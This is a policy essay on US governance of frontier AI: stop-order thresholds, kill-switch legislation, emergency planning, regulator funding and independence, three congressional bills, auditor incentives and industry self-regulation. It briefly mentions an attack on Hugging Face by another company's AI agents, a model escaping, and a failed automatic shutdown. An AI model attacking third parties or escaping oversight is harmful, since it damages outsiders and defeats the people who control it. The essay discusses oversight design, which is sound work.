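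Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the evidence that a risk is imminent may not exist until after the release. The July attack on Hugging Face, for instance, would probably not have met the threshold beforehand. A lower threshold for a short delay and a higher one for a long ban would deal with both problems. For example, an agency could delay a model for two weeks if the developer had skipped a required test, but would have to convince a court before blocking it for a year.

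An order to stop is useful only if the company can carry it out, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The oversight body could test this ability without warning.

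### Emergency plans and exercises

Wasil and colleagues noticed that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. They wanted written plans for particular emergencies, with triggers agreed in advance so that officials would not have to argue about whether an emergency had begun. They also proposed a new unit to forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers.

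A useful plan would name the person who can order a shutdown, their deputy, and the companies and agencies they must call. It would also cover what to do if the dangerous model is helping to run something essential, such as the defences of the electricity grid. Exercises should test whether the plan works at night, with incomplete information and one of the main people missing. Britain had not carried out most of Exercise Cygnus's recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. An AI oversight body should therefore publish the weaknesses each exercise revealed, leaving out any that would help an attacker, and tell Congress which ones it has fixed.

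### Stable money and independence

Congress or the White House can punish a small agency for an unwelcome finding by cutting its annual budget. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees that the law requires reactor operators and other licence holders to pay. If five AI developers shared the cost of a body with 200 specialists, each would pay $16 million a year. The fees should not depend on test results, and Congress should set the total, so that a company could not threaten to withhold its share.

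A law should also protect the body's leadership, though that protection will be imperfect. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft would have established CAISSI's predecessor in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary. This would have made the centre harder to abolish but not much more independent. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, and by law a president may remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without citing any of these grounds.

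Independent investigation, as practised by the NTSB, could be another protection. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that its investigators could criticise the department's regulators. After a serious AI incident, the oversight body might have to explain why it had approved the model. A few independent investigators with the power to compel evidence could examine the body's decisions as well as the company's.

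### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
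| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |

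The SAFE AI Act would need the most government staff, because federal employees would do the testing themselves. They would examine models both before a company used them internally and before release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require humans to keep a meaningful role in overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. The other two bills could start with a smaller agency, but it would still need enough experts to judge the private testers' work.

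The bills also differ on punishment. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation after an attack by another company's agents. Liability rules are hard to write well, however. The Institute for Security and Technology called liability the least settled part of OpenAI's blueprint, which endorsed the principle without providing a workable standard.

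Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the president signed the act on 1 July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. Congress could require incident reporting to start within 60 days, since companies do not need a finished testing system to report that a model has escaped.

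None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a considerable change. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework yet but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). A Senate draft in September again combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) instead calls federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling".

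That month a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had told senators that its minimum demands were binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and respect for state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand. Some lawmakers wanted much more, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a proposal for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

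A bill that does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. The sponsors will therefore almost certainly have to start again, though Democrats will then control Congress.

### Self-regulation, private audits and agreed limits

An industry body could start work sooner than any of these regulators. It could match the salaries AI companies pay, hire the people who built the newest models and change its standards in weeks. Such a body can have real power. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers, can fine firms or expel them from the industry, and the SEC must approve its rules. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's AI task force, oversaw FINRA when he ran the SEC.

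But FINRA has thousands of member firms and can expel one without much damage to the rest. An AI body might have only five or six important members, which would also pay most of its costs. They could agree on weak standards, or use strict ones to keep out new competitors. Nuclear self-regulation worked partly because the NRC could shut down a plant, so an AI body would need the backing of a government regulator with similar power.

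Private audits are more likely to work quickly. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, told Capitol Releases that government should rely on "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because the technology changes faster than laws. Auditors can specialise, and a developer's work would not stop if one president cut a federal testing budget. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

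Auditors have a reason to please whoever chooses and pays them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still soften a report to win the next contract. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

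AI models are much harder to measure than smoke, so the result may not fully apply to AI. Still, an AI law could easily copy the payment system. The July FRONTIER Act relied on a weaker safeguard, a yearly report by Congress's auditors on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a market is worth building for roughly five companies, when government testers might be faster and more independent.

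Developers could also agree on limits among themselves. In late November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. A company that slows down alone risks losing its place to a rival, and an agreement could remove that risk. It could also cover foreign developers that American regulators cannot inspect.

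The limits would need a reliable measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. An outside body would also have to check compliance, because a company that secretly broke the agreement could gain a large lead. Competitors that jointly restrict their products may violate antitrust law, so Congress might need to grant an exemption.

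### Objections to a permanent regulator

Permanence makes industry capture more likely. Inspectors get to know the people they inspect, and may hope to work for them later at several times the salary. Capture can be especially damaging when an agency also has a financial or political interest in the industry's growth, as the Minerals Management Service did. Congress addressed this conflict of interest in nuclear power in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated reactors. An AI law could similarly remove CAISI's duty to protect American companies from foreign regulation. Rotating inspectors among companies, making them wait before taking industry jobs, and publishing test results would also help. Capture is a serious risk, but relying on voluntary agreements gives companies even more influence.

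Rules go out of date, as Kupor warned, so Congress should let the agency revise technical thresholds every year. The agency might still be slow, as regulators often are, but its testers would see new models before most other people.

The hardest objection to answer is that a permanent oversight body would concentrate power. A president who could block models could use that power against a company that criticised the government, or to demand changes to what a model says about politics. But the White House already seems to have this power informally. A good law would restrict it by listing the dangers that justify an order, requiring written reasons and giving the company a quick appeal to a court. These limits might not restrain a president who was determined to ignore the law.

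Reviews can also slow useful work. If a company releases a model every four months and each finished model waits 30 days for review, the wait takes up a quarter of the cycle. In medicine or cyber-defence, such a delay could lead to deaths. Evaluators who work inside the company can test earlier versions during development, leaving only a few final checks. The June draft applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue. That limit would protect most small companies, but it would also exempt any that built something dangerous, so the duty to report incidents should probably apply more widely than the duty to undergo testing.

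### Dividing the work with a reserve

Permanent staff should do the work that depends on familiarity or legal power, such as inspecting companies, running routine tests, receiving incident reports and issuing orders. A reserve would supply extra people and rare skills, because it makes little sense to employ a full-time specialist in hospital equipment or satellite software for an emergency that might happen once in ten years.

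Suppose hackers copy the weights of an unreleased model on a Monday, and the company calls the oversight body's duty officer that evening. The permanent staff have already tested the model, so by the next morning they can warn other agencies what the thieves might be able to do with it. The staff also order the company to preserve its records, and they call in two reservists, a university expert on chip security and a biologist who has studied how AI can help design viruses. Both already have security clearances and start on Thursday. The permanent staff give them specific questions, compare their answers and decide whether to order further action.

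Employees of the affected company could explain how its systems work, but they should not advise on whether to penalise it. Reservists from a rival would also need to be kept from seeing the affected company's trade secrets. After the reservists returned to their jobs, the permanent staff would record the reservists' findings, change the tests and rehearse the same emergency the following year.
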